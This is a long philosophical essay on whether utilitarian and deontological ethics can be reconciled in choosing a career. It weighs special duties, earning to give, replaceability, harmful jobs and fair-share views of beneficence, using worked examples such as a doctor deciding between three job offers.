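# Whether utilitarian and deontological ethics can be reconciled in the choice of a life's work

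## What do utilitarianism and deontology ask of someone choosing a life's work?

Anyone a person could help, wherever they live, has some claim on that person's time. A parent, home town or country may have a further claim because of their relationship to that person. Utilitarianism treats everyone's well-being as equally important, and its only aim is to make the total as great as possible. Deontology allows for duties to particular people. On most days a person can respect both kinds of claim, but this can be harder when choosing a career, because the work that would do the most good may be far from the people with whom they have ties.

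### Doing the most good

Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one whose outcome is best. In *Deontology*, Piers Rawling states the simple version of consequentialism as a single overriding principle that you should, on every occasion, bring about the best state of affairs you can. Utilitarianism measures outcomes by total well-being and counts everyone's equally.

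The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits classic utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick defended, into eleven claims, a few of which matter most in choosing a career. A choice is right only if it produces the largest total of good minus bad. A benefit to one person counts exactly as much as a similar benefit to another. The ranking of outcomes also doesn't depend on who is judging, so a daughter and a stranger should agree on which of two outcomes is better. A small group's heavy losses can outweigh a large group's small gains, so the popular slogan about the greatest happiness for the greatest number is slightly inaccurate.

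For working life, this implies what Michael Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, calls the maximalist view, that a person must choose the career, and within it the job, that is best overall. Rawling notes that for a simple consequentialist, ties aside, every permissible act is also obligatory. Someone who turns down the best post for the second best therefore acts wrongly, even if the second-best post saves lives every week.

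For a classic utilitarian, promises and family ties matter only through their effects. If a medical student promises her parents that she will come home once she qualifies, the promise matters because breaking it would make them unhappy, not because she gave her word.

### What deontology adds

Deontology is the view that morality can require or forbid an act for reasons other than the total good it produces. Immanuel Kant and W. D. Ross are the usual examples of deontologists, though their theories differ a great deal. John Rawls's broad definition, quoted in *Duty and Deontology* (Herman, 2024), covers any theory that either does not define the good separately from the right or does not treat the right as whatever maximizes the good.

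Under that definition, a deontologist can accept that making the world better is one moral goal while denying that it is the only one. The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. He also holds that it is often the dominant consideration in career choice, but a deontologist need not agree.

Three parts of deontology matter for a career. One is the constraint, a moral bar on certain acts, such as harming someone, even when the act would produce more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) includes the standard example of a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them all. A simple consequentialist has to approve of killing the healthy patient if nothing else important follows from it, but a constraint forbids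 the killing. Some deontologists treat constraints as absolute, while others think they give way past some threshold, such as when thousands of people would otherwise die.

A special duty is one that a person owes only to particular people because of a relationship, role or promise. Philosophers also call it a special obligation or an associative duty. Rawling's example is the duty to stick by loved ones, which may require significant personal sacrifice and may hold even when abandoning them would do more good.

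A permission (also called an "option" or "prerogative") lets someone do less than the most good without acting wrongly. Benjamin Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, illustrates it with units of happiness. A person might be free to keep one unit for themselves, or give two to an old friend, instead of giving five to a stranger. Permissions also make it possible to go beyond the call of duty, which simple consequentialism rules out because it already requires people to do the most good they can.

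Special duties and permissions are easy to confuse because both can lead a person to help someone close to them. Someone who is only permitted to stay near a sick parent may also leave, but someone with a special duty to stay wrongs the parent by leaving, unless something weightier justifies it. Lange thinks common-sense morality includes both.

### Duties and reasons

A general duty, unlike a special duty, is one that a person owes to everyone simply as a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives an example. Someone in a bar knows that a man has slipped poison into the drink of the woman on the next stool, and ought to warn her. This duty is general because sitting beside her only puts them in a position to help, and anyone else who knew about the poison and could speak up would have the same duty. A promise to remind someone, whenever they start to drink,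 that they have given up alcohol for Lent creates a special duty. The promise is part of the basic explanation of that duty, and a bystander who never made the promise does not have it.

A related distinction is between agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for anyone able to act on them, and agent-relative reasons, which refer back to the person who has them, as in "she is my mother". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of phoning a friend. If the reason to call is that it would make someone happy, there is just as much reason to call a stranger who would be equally pleased. If the reason is that it would make *my friend* happy, it refers back to the caller, and other people may not share it.

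Utilitarians hold that all reasons are ultimately agent-neutral, while special duties give people agent-relative reasons. But not all agent-relative reasons come from special duties. The constraint against killing is agent-relative even though it is a duty to everyone. Deontologists who accept it in its strict form hold that a person must not kill even to stop others from committing several killings.

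### Why a career is a hard case

Small conflicts between duty and opportunity are often easy to settle. Rawling imagines someone who must break a fairly trivial promise to take up a great career opportunity, and thinks they should break it and apologise later. The right choice is much less clear when the opportunity would mean missing a parent's last years.

Part of the difficulty is how much time a career takes. EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), an interview with Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the calculation behind the name: 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. At sixteen waking hours a day, that is about a third of a person's waking life over those four decades. In *Your most important decision*, Todd calls this time the biggest resource most people have for making a difference, and estimates that a 1% gain in a career's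 impact would justify spending up to 800 hours working out how to get it. He adds in an aside that readers who need to take care of themselves and their immediate family should do that first. Most people would agree, but utilitarians and deontologists disagree about what the aside leaves open, which is how much care to give, for how long, and how much others may lose as a result.

A career also shapes who a person becomes, and it settles in advance thousands of smaller choices about whom to help. A doctor who joins a clinic does not ask each morning whether the patients in the waiting room are the ones she should be treating, because she mostly answered that question when she took the job. This fits well with Herman's account of duty, which objects to the picture of a person who picks the right option and is then done until the next choice. On this account, many duties last over time and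 keep guiding a person as circumstances change. For example, one visit would presumably not discharge a daughter's duty to her ailing father.

"In advance" needs some qualification, because Todd adds in the EconTalk interview that a career is a series of next steps, which people can revise as they learn what suits them. That is reassuring about the choice of skills and sectors, but less so about a parent's illness, which may be over before they can change course.

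People use both kinds of reasoning about their careers, at least in hindsight. In *Moral Reasoning Strategies and Wise Career Decision Making at School and University*, McLoughlin, Pendrous and colleagues (2023) asked 491 UK adults to describe past career decisions. They coded 2,143 instances of consequentialist reasoning, 649 of deontological reasoning, and 1,024 of reasoning about character and virtue. Respondents who used more consequentialist reasoning tended to use less deontological reasoning. These counts are not evidence that most people are utilitarians about work, however, because the labels were loose. "Consequentialist" included reasoning that aimed only at the person's own advantage, and "deontological" could include going to university because most people at school did.

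### A doctor with three offers

An invented example makes the conflict easier to see. Its numbers measure nothing real and serve only to show how the theories work.

A doctor has three job offers. Working at a clinic in her home town would give 10 units of benefit to her ailing father and 20 to the townspeople. Working at the health ministry would give 3 to her father and 60 to her compatriots. Working on a programme abroad would give 120 to strangers and nothing to her father. Leaving home for either of the last two jobs would reduce her own well-being by 15 units, which matters only where her own interests are at issue.

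| Offer | Father | Townspeople | Compatriots | Strangers abroad | Total for others | Cost to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-town clinic | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Health ministry | 3 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 63 | 15 |
| Programme abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 15 |

A unit is the same amount of well-being whoever receives it. The table doesn't weight the units, because the dispute is over whether a unit for her father should count more in her decision than a unit for a stranger. The example also treats the figures as certain, which no real doctor could do.

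Each benefit is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if someone else does. This comparison accounts for replaceability, the idea that if one person declines a job, someone else will usually do it. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) measures the consequences of a career decision this way. If the programme would achieve 300 units with the next candidate and 420 with her, the benefit of her taking the job is 120 units. Likewise, the 10 units for her father are what he gains from having her at the clinic instead of another doctor.

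Cholbi uses "career" for a line of work and "job" for a particular post, so the doctor already has her career and is choosing a job. The difference is small for her if she expects to stay in the job she takes for most of her working life.

On the utilitarian view, the doctor should choose the programme abroad. Strictly, a utilitarian would also count her own loss, but subtracting 15 from each of the two posts away from home leaves the order unchanged, with 105 for the programme, 48 for the ministry and 30 for the clinic. The ministry is a wrong choice on this view, even though she would do good there.

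Deontologists have more to consider and may not agree among themselves. None of the offers breaks a constraint. A general duty to help people counts in favour of going abroad, a special duty to her father counts in favour of the clinic, and any duty she has to her country counts in favour of the ministry post. If she is permitted to do less than the most good, she might take any of the three. If she chooses the clinic over the programme abroad, her father gains 10 units and the town gains 20, but strangers go without 120.

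### What "reconciled" could mean

Reconciling the two theories could mean any of four things, and achieving one does not mean achieving the others.

The most modest form of reconciliation is for both theories to give the same verdict, which they often do. Rawling points out that in ordinary circumstances consequentialists and deontologists will both tell people not to kill the innocent, and that they disagree over far-fetched cases. But having to choose between an ailing parent and a good offer elsewhere is ordinary, and the theories can disagree there too. They could agree about the doctor's case if her special duties were weak, or if the ministry post and the programme abroad both did less good than the clinic. That agreement could disappear if the figures changed.

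A more ambitious approach derives one theory's duties from the other. A utilitarian might argue, for example, that the world goes best when people look after their own families, so the doctor does have a duty to her father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such derived duties from genuine special duties. A derived duty has weight only to the extent that fulfilling it promotes the general good. If a person can give *x* units of good to a friend or *x* + 1 to a stranger, with no further effects on anyone, the derived duty has no force and the person ought to help the stranger.

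Alternatively, one theory might contain both a duty to promote everyone's good and duties to particular people, with neither derived from the other. Some philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory could be written as a version of consequentialism, for instance by letting the value of an outcome depend on who is evaluating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, if they are right, calling a theory consequentialist means little. A theory rewritten in this way could imply that the doctor should go home to her father. It would still be called consequentialist, but it would lack the agent-neutrality that made utilitarianism conflict with special duties.

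Finally, a person might have a defensible way to decide between the two claims. The doctor has to answer three employers, probably within weeks, and philosophers may never agree on which theory is true. A method for deciding under those conditions could be sound even if every attempt at agreement, derivation or a single theory had failed. Conversely, she might accept a theory that contains both duties and still not know which job to take.

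## Which career does the most good, and may it be one that does harm?

A utilitarian would tell the doctor to go abroad, but would also ask why she is considering only three jobs. She might do more good by finding better-paid work and giving away much of her salary, a strategy now known as earning to give. MacAskill made the case for it in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014. He ranks careers only by how much altruistic reason a person has to choose them, and leaves open whether anyone must choose the top one.

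### Four arguments for earning to give

MacAskill imagines Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She could work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world, earning an average of $50,000 a year over her lifetime. Or she could take a job with expected average earnings of $150,000 a year and donate two thirds. Either way she lives on $50,000, so her own standard of living doesn't affect the comparison.

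MacAskill argues that the lucrative job is more ethical than the charity job because it does more to "make a difference". Most people would apply the same test but favor the charity job.

His first argument rests on the pay gap. Sophie's $100,000 donation would pay two charity workers, one to do the job she turned down and one more. His second is that money is fungible. It can go to almost any cause, so a donor can pick the best programme, while a job seeker depends on who is hiring. This choice matters because the Disease Control Priorities Project found that the best health programmes in the developing world did 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one.

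Another argument for donating is that Sophie will probably change her mind over 30 years about which cause matters most, and redirecting a donation is much easier than moving from a job in poverty relief to one in green technology. The last argument, replaceability, is that someone else would take whichever job Sophie turns down. If she would save ten lives a week at the charity and the next candidate would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. The next candidate for the lucrative job would probably donate very little, so nearly all of Sophie's donation is money that charities would not otherwise get.

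MacAskill then multiplies. He supposes that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would happen without her. Halving the value of the charity job doubles the advantage of donating:

2 × 10 × 2 = 40

From this he draws the "Weak Claim" that taking a higher-paid but "morally innocuous" career and donating is typically ethically better than working for a charity. A career is innocuous if there is no strong non-consequentialist reason against it, and his examples include engineering, pharmacy and private medicine.

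### What the fortyfold figure depends on

The factor of ten matters most, and it comes from comparing the best charity Sophie could fund with an ordinary one she could join. If she could get a job at the charity she would otherwise fund, that factor would become one and the total would fall from forty to four. If that charity also had no other suitable candidate, the total would fall to two. The uncertainty argument adds no factor of its own, but it gives some support to the factor of ten, because a donor can keep moving to whatever looks best.

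Two of the three factors also depend on each other, because a donated salary can replace a worker only if there is a good one to hire. When charities have many strong applicants, Sophie is easy to replace and her donations achieve a lot. A shortage of suitable applicants makes her harder to replace and also reduces what her donations can achieve.

Research on doctors allows a rough check. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, Gregory Lewis, a former clinician, starts from an estimate that the average UK doctor saves about 70 lives over a career. An *additional* doctor saves far fewer, because the UK already has about 300 doctors per 100,000 people, and when one leaves, the others take over the most important work. Lewis first compares countries and estimates that an additional doctor saves about seven lives. Controlling for wealth, education and other influences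 on health roughly halves that figure. It falls to one or two after allowing for the contribution of nurses and other staff, and for the fact that another applicant would fill the place at medical school. Todd's figure in the EconTalk interview is a little higher, at about one life per ten years of work.

In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)*, Lewis applies the model to other countries and calculates how much someone would have to donate, at $5,000 per life saved, to do as much good as an additional doctor does in a 40-year career. The unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The last column below compares those donations with the $4 million Sophie would give over 40 years.

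| Where the additional doctor works | DALYs prevented per year | Equivalent donation over a career | Sophie's $4 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.5 | $17,000 | 235 |
| India | 14 | $93,000 | 43 |
| Kenya | 62 | $413,000 | 10 |
| Burundi | 141 | $940,000 | 4 |

MacAskill's fortyfold estimate is about right for India and ten times too high for Burundi. The multiples would double if half of Sophie's work would have happened without her. All these figures are uncertain, because the link between doctors and health was no longer statistically significant once Lewis controlled for other factors. Donating does more good in every row, but how much more depends heavily on where Sophie would have worked.

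It also depends on her earning the money and giving it away for four decades. MacAskill admits that she might burn out, fail to get a high-paying job, or pick up her colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests that she make a public pledge, or try the job for a year or two to see how serious the risks are.

For the doctor with three offers, donating could reduce the conflict between helping her father and helping strangers abroad. The clinic produces 30 units of benefit and the programme 120, so the two jobs would tie if she worked at the clinic and her donations did 90 units more good than any she would make from abroad. A small-town salary may not be enough for that, but if it were, she could stay near her father and a utilitarian would not object. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* similarly notes that people with dependants may be unable to live on a charity wage but can still do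 a lot of good by donating from a better-paid job.

### How the advice has changed

MacAskill soon became less enthusiastic about earning to give. Writing for 80,000 Hours (2015), he asked the team, himself included, what share of altruistic graduates from a good university who were open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. The four answers ranged from 10% to 20%, and his own was 15%. His main reason was that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to help others most, reported being shorter of talent than of money. Some very large donors had also arrived. He regretted how prominently 80,000 Hours had featured earning to give in its early publicity.

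The change of view depends on the cause. MacAskill noted that someone who favours direct cash transfers to the very poor should probably put the share above 10%, since a cash programme can always use more money. Others disagreed with the low figure altogether. In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, Hurford suggested a share closer to 50%, perhaps as high as 80%, though without much confidence.

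That same month the organisation also softened its position on replaceability. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives several reasons why a replacement may cancel out less of a worker's impact than the simple argument implies. The employer may find nobody else at that salary, the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up, and the runner-up may do something useful elsewhere. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that this last effect is worth less to someone who doesn't share the runner-up's priorities.

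Some readers had used the simple argument to conclude that good jobs were pointless or that harmful jobs did no harm. 80,000 Hours rejected both conclusions in most circumstances, because half of a large benefit or harm is still large. It apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, including as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. The correction weakens MacAskill's illustration, in which the next candidate does nine tenths as well, more than it weakens his arithmetic, which already assumed only half.

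80,000 Hours now advises that earning to give is not typically the best way to have an impact, though many people should consider it. Its main example of earning to give is Jeff Kaufman, a Google software engineer who gave away half of a $250,000 salary, nearly enough to pay two charity chief executives $65,000 each. The comparison doesn't prove he did more good than he would have at a charity, since there may have been no good chief executives in need of funding. In 2022 Kaufman left Google to help build a system for detecting pandemics early, and he now expects most of his impact to come from the work itself.

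The current advice also limits earning to give to jobs that are morally neutral or better. MacAskill's paper had gone further.

### The case for taking a harmful job

MacAskill's Strong Claim is that it is often better to give to charity from a higher-paid but "morally controversial" career than from a lower-paid innocuous one. A career is controversial if there is typically a strong non-consequentialist reason against it. His examples are petrochemicals, the arms industry and speculation on wheat prices. Such jobs can pay more because fewer people want them.

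He does not defend "reprehensible" careers, such as those of a hit man, a concentration camp guard or a child trafficker, because the non-consequentialist reasons against them are usually much stronger. He also thinks that a morally sensitive person would be very unlikely to be able to do such work, and that anyone who did it would give philanthropy a bad name.

MacAskill's main argument is that a replaceable worker may leave the supposed victims no worse off. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she had refused, someone else would have taken the job and the company would have emitted just as much carbon dioxide. Her donations help some people, and her taking the job harms nobody who would otherwise have escaped harm. She might also find ways to cut emissions. MacAskill argues that the world's worst-off people, if they understood this, would ask her to take the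 job.

He compares her to Jim, a traveller in Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*. Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Killing one leaves nobody worse off, because all twenty would otherwise die. Williams thought utilitarianism probably gave the right answer in Jim's case but objected that it made the answer look obvious.

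Wheat speculation is harder to defend, because Sophie would make different trades from her replacement and so harm different people. MacAskill's defence relies on her foreseeing the harm but not intending it. He argues that if she does less harm than her replacement would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. If she does as much harm or more, the good from her donations has to be much greater than the harm.

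The petrochemical case has a weakness of its own. When discussing charities, MacAskill accepts that a good selection process picks the person who will do the job best. If oil companies also select well, Sophie will probably be better than her replacement at producing oil, and so add to the harm. She could avoid this by working badly on purpose, but then she might lose the salary she wants to give away.

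MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thinks any objection to harmful jobs must explain why Schindler acted well. But the people Schindler saved were in immediate danger from the regime he was supplying. A person could admire him and still think that a graduate choosing between an oil company and an engineering firm is in a very different position.

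### Harm that donations may not repair

Even on utilitarian terms, donations may not make up for the harm a career does. A critic of MacAskill, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn’t work...*, cites Brooke Allen, who worked in finance for more than 30 years. Allen asked how much everyone in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans into investments, would have to donate to undo the harm they had caused. His answer was "More than they have ever made." The critic adds that donors can easily estimate how many lives their gifts save but can hardly trace their own share of the damage, so they are likely to judge themselves too favourably.

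80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job...*, an article that MacAskill co-wrote, compares the harm done by working in finance with the good done by donating part of the salary. In its example, someone in finance earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. The article estimates that this gift does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans, and that an average finance worker does about $70,000 of harm to the US economy each year. On these figures, the benefits are more than 50 times as large as the harm.

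This doesn't refute Allen, because he was talking about one line of business and the estimate is an average for the whole sector. The same paper says that some executives who oversaw reckless lending before the 2008 crisis probably did harm that their donations could not have outweighed. A utilitarian therefore has to look at the particular job.

A career that does more good than harm may still not satisfy a deontologist. If a donor earned her money from mortgages that borrowers didn't understand, the bed nets she buys don't help a family that lost its home to one of those mortgages. That family can still object, even though she has helped other people.

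### George and the integrity objection

Williams's other example is George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work, partly because of poor health. His wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival without his scruples, who will probably push the research forward faster.

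George's duty to his family and the general good both give him reason to take the job. His children would benefit from his salary, and the world would be safer with a reluctant chemist in the laboratory than with an eager one. If he still has good reason to refuse, it must be something other than family duty or the general good.

Williams locates it in the idea that each person is specially responsible for what they do, rather than for what other people do. Utilitarianism is incompatible with this idea, since it implies that George would be as responsible for the rival's research if he refused the job as he would be for his own if he took it. Williams calls this negative responsibility, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains as the denial of any morally significant difference between doing something and allowing it to happen.

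This is also why Williams thinks utilitarianism threatens integrity, by which he means living by one's own deepest commitments. George would have to treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one item in a calculation and set it aside whenever the total came out against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* notes that much of his work is about how moral theory can avoid alienating people from what they care about most. His remark that a man who stops to justify saving his wife has "one thought too many" reflects the same concern.

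A utilitarian might reply that the job would make George so miserable that taking it would no longer do the most good. Williams doesn't think this works. If George is miserable because he believes he has done wrong, then from a utilitarian point of view his misery rests on a mistake, and in any case it is only one man's misery. George is also too obscure for his example to influence many people.

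MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George but argues that most people considering a controversial career are not like George. Many have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance, and many students are still deciding what their commitments should be. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for an oil company because the people who work there usually make climate change worse. If she could do more to limit climate change by taking the job and donating her salary, her deeper commitment favours taking it. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing.

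The Engels example shows that distasteful work can express a person's convictions, but the argument about mistaken commitments seems to prove too much. If George opposes chemical weapons only because he wants fewer of them, he too makes the campaigner's mistake if he refuses the job, since he would slow the research down by taking it. Yet MacAskill has granted that George may have a strong reason to refuse. To keep that concession, he must allow that some commitments are about a person's own conduct, such as never helping to make these weapons. A climate campaigner could have the same kind of commitment about oil, and she would not be making a mistake.

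However, the integrity objection gives George a reason to refuse only because he opposes chemical weapons, so it gives no reason to his rival, who does not. Anyone who thinks the rival should also refuse needs a constraint that applies to people whatever they care about.

### Why a replacement may be no excuse

80,000 Hours gives an example of such a constraint. If a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. The victim would have died anyway, so the outcome is almost the same, but the person who fired first has committed murder.

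Replaceability measures how the world would differ if a person had acted otherwise. A constraint limits what that person may do to someone else, and a deontologist can hold that the victim has a complaint against whoever caused the harm. "Someone else would have done it" does not answer that complaint. If it did, every candidate for a harmful job could use the same excuse, and nobody would be to blame for the harm even though one of them had caused it.

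Suppose the doctor receives a fourth offer, from a company that wants her to promote a painkiller it knows to be dangerously addictive. Her work would reduce patients' well-being by 40 units, and so would the next candidate's. She would donate enough to raise strangers' well-being by 150 units. In a table that counts only the difference she makes, the harm to patients would be zero, and the offer would score 150, compared with 120 for the programme abroad. A deontologist would say that she still does 40 units of harm, and would ask whether anything justifies it.

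Deontologists can disagree about the answer, because few think that every harm is forbidden. 80,000 Hours lists factors that philosophers think matter, including whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the people harmed have consented, and whether anyone is being exploited. 80,000 Hours' rough impression is that many people would permit a serious wrong if the benefits were 100 times the harm. More consequentialist thinkers might accept 10 times, while stricter deontologists might require more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times might be enough. In the painkiller case, the benefits are less than four times the harm and the doctor would earn the money by misleading patients, so most deontologists would tell her to refuse.

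Jim's case also differs from Sophie's in consent. The captives are begging Jim to accept the captain's offer. Nobody has asked the people whom the oil company harms, and MacAskill relies on what they would say if they were well informed. A deontologist may doubt that imagined consent can make harm permissible as real consent can.

It is harder to say where the constraint stops. The critic writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that the replaceability argument contains no moral limit of its own, since a drug trafficker could use it as easily as a banker. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, built houses and schools and probably thought of himself as a national hero. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that replaceability matters only for controversial careers, which do harm indirectly, through a system that no single worker controls. It would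 not matter for reprehensible careers, which involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights.

The critic replies with a case of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill. Together the doses kill, and all ten men have done something terrible, so a small share in a harm is not enough to excuse someone. But the poisoners are working together to kill, and an engineer at an oil company has no such aim, so Chappell's distinction still has some force.

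A constraint against doing harm is also different from a goal of minimising it. In *How Should Career Choice Ethics Address Ignorance-Related Harms?*, du Buisson (2022) proposes that altruists choose the career in which they are likely to do the least harm, with particular attention to harm that privileged people cause through ignorance. On this view, someone offered a post as health minister should take it if the other candidates would do more harm. By the same reasoning, George should take the laboratory job. A constraint could forbid him to take it even though his refusal would lead to more weapons research.

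Consequentialists and deontologists may often give the same advice. 80,000 Hours now holds that people should almost always avoid seriously harmful jobs, even if they care only about consequences. Such work can damage a person's reputation and character, people tend to overestimate the good they will do, and there is often a harmless job that is nearly as good. Its tentative list of jobs to avoid includes weapons development, which would probably rule out George's laboratory. But these reasons depend on the facts. If the drawbacks were small and the rival dangerous enough, a consequentialist would tell George to take the job, while a deontologist could still tell him to refuse.

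## May a person choose a career that does less good than another?

The doctor would harm nobody by taking the clinic job in her home town, but she would do less good there than abroad. A utilitarian says she may not take the job, while most people think she may. The same disagreement comes up whenever someone turns down more useful work for a harmless job they like better.

### The case for a strict duty

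At seventeen, Karl Marx wrote in a school essay, *Reflections of a Young Man on The Choice of a Profession* (1835), that the chief guide in choosing a profession must be mankind's welfare and one's own perfection. He argued that the two could not conflict, because people can perfect themselves only by working for the good of others. He added that someone who works only for himself may become a famous scholar or an excellent poet, but never a truly great man.

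MacAskill reads Marx's essay as arguing that everyone is morally required to choose an altruistic career, and adds that it is not evidence of his later views. The essay is a little less strict than this reading suggests. Marx says a young man's first duty is to think seriously about the choice, and that someone free to choose any profession "may" take the one that gives the most scope to work for mankind. He also warns against work that a person lacks the health or talent to do. But he avoids the hard case by optimistically assuming that serving others always perfects the person who does it. If that were true, the doctor would lose nothing important by going abroad and would not need permission to stay at home.

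The philosopher Norman Care acknowledged the conflict that Marx denied. He argued for a strict duty in "Career Choice" (1984) and developed the argument in two later books, which the chemist Jeffrey Kovac draws on in *Moral Rules, Moral Ideals, and Use-Inspired Research* (2007).

Care begins by saying that a need usually matters only as much as the purpose it serves, so no one is obliged to give a burglar the crowbar he needs. But some people need food, shelter or medical care to lead a decent life, and Care thinks others must meet those needs whatever sacrifice that takes. He then points to three well-known facts: much of the world's population is destitute, living standards differ enormously between rich and poor countries, and governments and charities are doing far too little about it. He concludes that "competent" people, meaning those able both to fulfil themselves and to help others,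 must put service ahead of self-realization in major decisions such as choosing a career.

The duty Care describes is strict partly because other people are not doing enough. If everyone were able to pursue their own projects, he would let people choose careers to suit themselves. If some people were not, but institutions were effectively relieving their deprivation, he would allow a mixture of service and self-realization.

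Care's three facts show that there is a strong reason to help. Whether people are required to help at almost any personal sacrifice is disputed, and Kovac, who is sympathetic, admits that Care does not completely justify this requirement. Kovac treats service as an ideal for scientists instead of a rule, so a scientist who falls short of it does nothing wrong. He points out that scientists who neglect their own careers may lose their funding and end up helping nobody, and that many lack the training to work on the most urgent problems. A utilitarian could accept both points, because they show only that a scientist's most useful career may look less selfless than expected, not that she may choose a less useful one.

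### Career as part of who a person is

Cholbi argues against a strict duty by comparing careers with marriages. In his example, Stella adores Truman and wants to marry him, and her family and their friends hope he will agree. Truman likes her but doesn't love her enough for the marriage to be good for him. Marrying her would devastate him, and although refusing would devastate more people, nobody thinks he has to marry her. Cholbi explains this by saying that marriage is an identity-based choice, one that settles who a person is and will become. He thinks choosing a career is too, so morality should largely leave it to the individual, apart from ruling out careers such as assassin.

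The example would be more convincing if Truman had less to lose. As it stands, the harm to him could explain why he may refuse, without any appeal to identity. But suppose he would be slightly happier with Stella than without her. Most people would still say that he may turn her down, and here identity seems a better explanation than harm.

Motives also matter more in marriage than in work, which weakens the comparison. A husband who married out of duty would be withholding much of what his wife wanted from the marriage, but a patient with malaria gets the same drugs from a doctor who would rather be somewhere else.

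Care also accepted the premise about identity. He wrote, in a passage Cholbi quotes, that "one may be, in important part, one's career." He still thought that competent people should choose a career of service. A career's importance to a person's identity shows that a strict duty would be very demanding, but it doesn't settle whether morality may be that demanding.

### Doing a fair share

Cholbi doesn't give jobs the same protection as careers. A neuroscientist who studies addiction can use her knowledge to treat it or to make cigarettes more addictive, and Cholbi thinks that choice has to meet a moral standard. The doctor already has her career, so she is also choosing a job.

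Cholbi's test case is Gina, who is finishing a master's degree in biochemistry. A university has offered her a job in immunology research, which she would enjoy and which may eventually lead to treatments for unpleasant but not life-threatening diseases. A company called ChemStart wants her to lobby officials to approve a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. The lobbying job would probably do more good, but Cholbi thinks it is permissible for her to turn it down.

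One of his reasons is that the demand would never end. Gina might hope to go back to research once officials had approved the drug, but by then some company would have another lifesaving drug to promote, and she would have to lobby for that one too. He also points out that several of her classmates could do the lobbying, and asks why the duty should fall on her.

The point about her classmates is a weak objection to utilitarianism. If a classmate would do the job equally well, Gina would save no extra babies by taking it, and a utilitarian who took this into account might well recommend the laboratory. The objection that utilitarianism's demands are endless is stronger, because it would remain even if Gina were the only suitable lobbyist.

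Cholbi proposes instead that improving the world is a collective duty, and each person owes only the share that would fall to them if everyone else did their part. People who have had happy lives, benefited from just institutions or had many jobs to choose from probably owe a larger share. Someone who can't find a job that does enough good can make up the difference by volunteering or giving to charity. Gina's research would do enough good, so she may choose it.

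The principle behind this comes from Liam Murphy's *The Demands of Beneficence* (1993), which argues that the duty to help others should not demand more of a person because other people fail to comply with it. Care, by contrast, treats other people's failure to do enough as one of the reasons the duty is so strict.

Suppose 100 patients need treatment and ten doctors could each treat ten of them. If five doctors refuse, the other five could still treat everyone by taking twenty patients each. The fair-share view permits each of them to stop at ten, which leaves 50 patients untreated.

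It seems unfair that five doctors should have to work twice as hard because their colleagues won't work, but the untreated patients need help just as much as if all ten had turned up. Critics of Murphy give the example of two bystanders and two drowning children. If one bystander walks away, the other has done a fair share after saving one child, yet it would be appalling to leave the second to drown. Murphy replies that such a person would be shockingly callous, but that our horror at their character doesn't prove they have broken a duty of beneficence. Many people will find that hard to accept, because the callousness seems to consist in ignoring what the second child is owed.

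In *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, Theron Pummer (2025) imagines someone drowning thousands of miles away, whom you could save by pressing a button that puts a lifebuoy within reach. Many others could help, including the government responsible for the area, but you are confident they won't. Pummer thinks you must press the button despite the distance, even if it requires a significant sacrifice.

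The doctors who turned up therefore have a fair complaint against the five who stayed away. That complaint may be a reason to ask less of the doctors who came than Care requires, but it doesn't show that their duty is the same as it would have been if everyone had helped.

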